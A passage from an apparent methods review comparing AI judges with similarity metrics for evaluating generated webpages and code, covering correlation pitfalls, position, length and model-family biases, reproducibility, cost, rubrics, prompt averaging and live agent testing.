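Comparing published correlations across studies can favour either AI judges or similarity scores, depending on which studies are compared. *LongWebBench* reports a Spearman's rho of 0.87 for its judge, while CLIP similarity reached only 0.34 on the MRWeb pages. But CLIP similarity reached 0.72 in AnimWeb-Bench, while the judge that Yang and colleagues used reached 0.44.

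The datasets differ in ways that change a correlation even when the metric stays the same. AnimWeb-Bench compared eight models of very different strength. The 0.44 correlation was computed on pages from a single model, so their quality varied much less. *LongWebBench* averaged scores from three annotators, while MRWeb used up to 14, who answered a different question about different pages.

Comparing correlations from different datasets can be misleading. In the code results, METEOR's tau of 0.69 on Hearthstone is higher than ICE-Score's 0.59 on CoNaLa, but METEOR's tau on CoNaLa is only 0.38. To show which method agrees with people better, both methods have to score the same outputs and be checked against the same human grades.

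### Order, length and family resemblance

Wang and colleagues found that AI judges often changed their verdict when two pieces of code swapped places. Judging each pair in both orders exposes this bias and stops either output from benefiting from its position, but it doubles the number of judgements. It also doesn't reveal which output is better when the two verdicts conflict, so a judge with a strong position bias will produce many ties.

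Judges may also be too lenient towards long answers. When Wang and colleagues had models summarise code, many of them explained it line by line instead of stating its purpose. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.25 with the experts' scores, while ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference, reached 0.48. The team suspects that the judges didn't mark down the long-winded summaries. The study only covered summaries of code, and testing for the same leniency towards programs would require pairs of programs that differ only in unnecessary length.

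A judge may prefer outputs by its own model family. Liu, Kou and colleagues avoided this risk by choosing judges for the webpages from families that hadn't written any of them. Yang and colleagues had four different models judge the same systems, which gives a small test of the bias:

| Judge | GPT-5 | UI2Code^N | Before reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 89.7 | 88.6 | 79.3 | 41.9 |
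| GLM-4.5V | 93.2 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 33.1 |

UI2Code^N and the judge GLM-4.5V both belong to the GLM family, but GLM-4.5V gives GPT-5 a larger lead over UI2Code^N than any other judge does. This comparison shows no sign that GLM-4.5V favours its own family, although it is a weak test because it covers only two models that perform similarly.

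Training can create a similar bias between unrelated models. Yang and colleagues trained a judge on Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences, then used that judge to train UI2Code^N to improve existing drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the final test of this skill. UI2Code^N succeeded on 94% of the synthetic pages, compared with 68% for GPT-5, but some of that lead may come from its training to match Gemini's preferences.

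### Small defects and changing judges

The same table shows that a judge-based score can't be interpreted without knowing which judge produced it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy is 33% with one judge and 57% with another, a wider gap than between most competing models. All four judges rank the systems identically, so a comparison within one study is fairly safe. A new result can be safely compared with one from an older paper only if both used the same judge version, prompt and pass mark. Repeating an evaluation exactly can also become impossible when a company retires the judge model, whereas CLIP's published weights don't change.

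Repeating a test with the same judge changes the results less. When Yang and colleagues generated and judged the pages five times, each system's accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points.

Judges that handle whole pages well can still miss small improvements. On 100 Design2Code pages, o4-mini agreed with people 92% of the time. When it had to say which of two versions of a page was closer to the original, agreement fell to 77%, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLM-4.5V scored only 62% in a similar test, not far above the 50% that guessing would give if there were no ties. After training on 8,500 comparisons labelled by Gemini, it reached 94%. A stronger or specially trained judge helps a lot with fine details, but researchers still have to check each new judge against people.

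The cost of an AI judge depends on how many ratings it gives each page. Xiong and colleagues use one prompt for the overall rating and one for each of five aspects, and run each prompt three times, for a total of 18 ratings per page. Rating Design2Code's 484 pages this way takes 8,712 ratings for every version of every system. In the same study, a GPT-5.4 call with two screenshots, the page's code and a short answer cost 1.8 cents, so those 8,712 ratings would cost about $157. This is cheap compared with paying people, but CLIP can compare the same screenshots in seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

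### How much rubrics, panels and live testing help

A rubric tells the judge what to consider and what each score means. Xiong and colleagues use a seven-point scale for single aspects, because an overall score mixes errors that are hard to weigh against each other. They describe every point on the scale, from "completely unfaithful" to a perfect match, but don't report how well the judge would have done without these descriptions.

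More detailed instructions don't reliably help AI judges agree with people, though the code results are a rough test of this. Compared with the one-sentence prompt, ICE-Score's criteria and steps raised tau by 0.17 on CoNaLa and 0.07 on bug fixes, but lowered it by 0.08 on Hearthstone. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code judges, similarly concludes that verdicts depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

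Averaging the scores from all six of SWE-Judge's prompts, without selecting among them, beat the one-sentence prompt by 0.15 on CoNaLa, 0.03 on Hearthstone and 0.26 on bug fixes. The average was also much better than ICE-Score alone on Hearthstone and bug fixes, and about equal on CoNaLa. Averaging reduces the effect of a prompt that suits a task badly. But all six prompts went to GPT-4o mini, so averaging can't correct mistakes that the model makes whatever the prompt.

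Live testing checks for faults that no screenshot shows. In the second part of *LongWebBench*, one AI agent carries out a task on the generated page, such as filtering a list, and another checks after every step whether the page responded correctly. People who inspected 455 of these steps agreed with the second agent's verdict 89% of the time. Most steps succeed, so an agent that always reported success would also be right fairly often.

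The checker's errors also add up over a task, which succeeds only if every step does. The inspected tasks had 4.7 steps on average. If mistakes were independent, the checker would get every step right in only about 59% of tasks. Still, the live test measures whether a page works, which visual scores can't. Pages by Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest visual scores in the benchmark, passed 87% of the steps but completed only 58% of the tasks.
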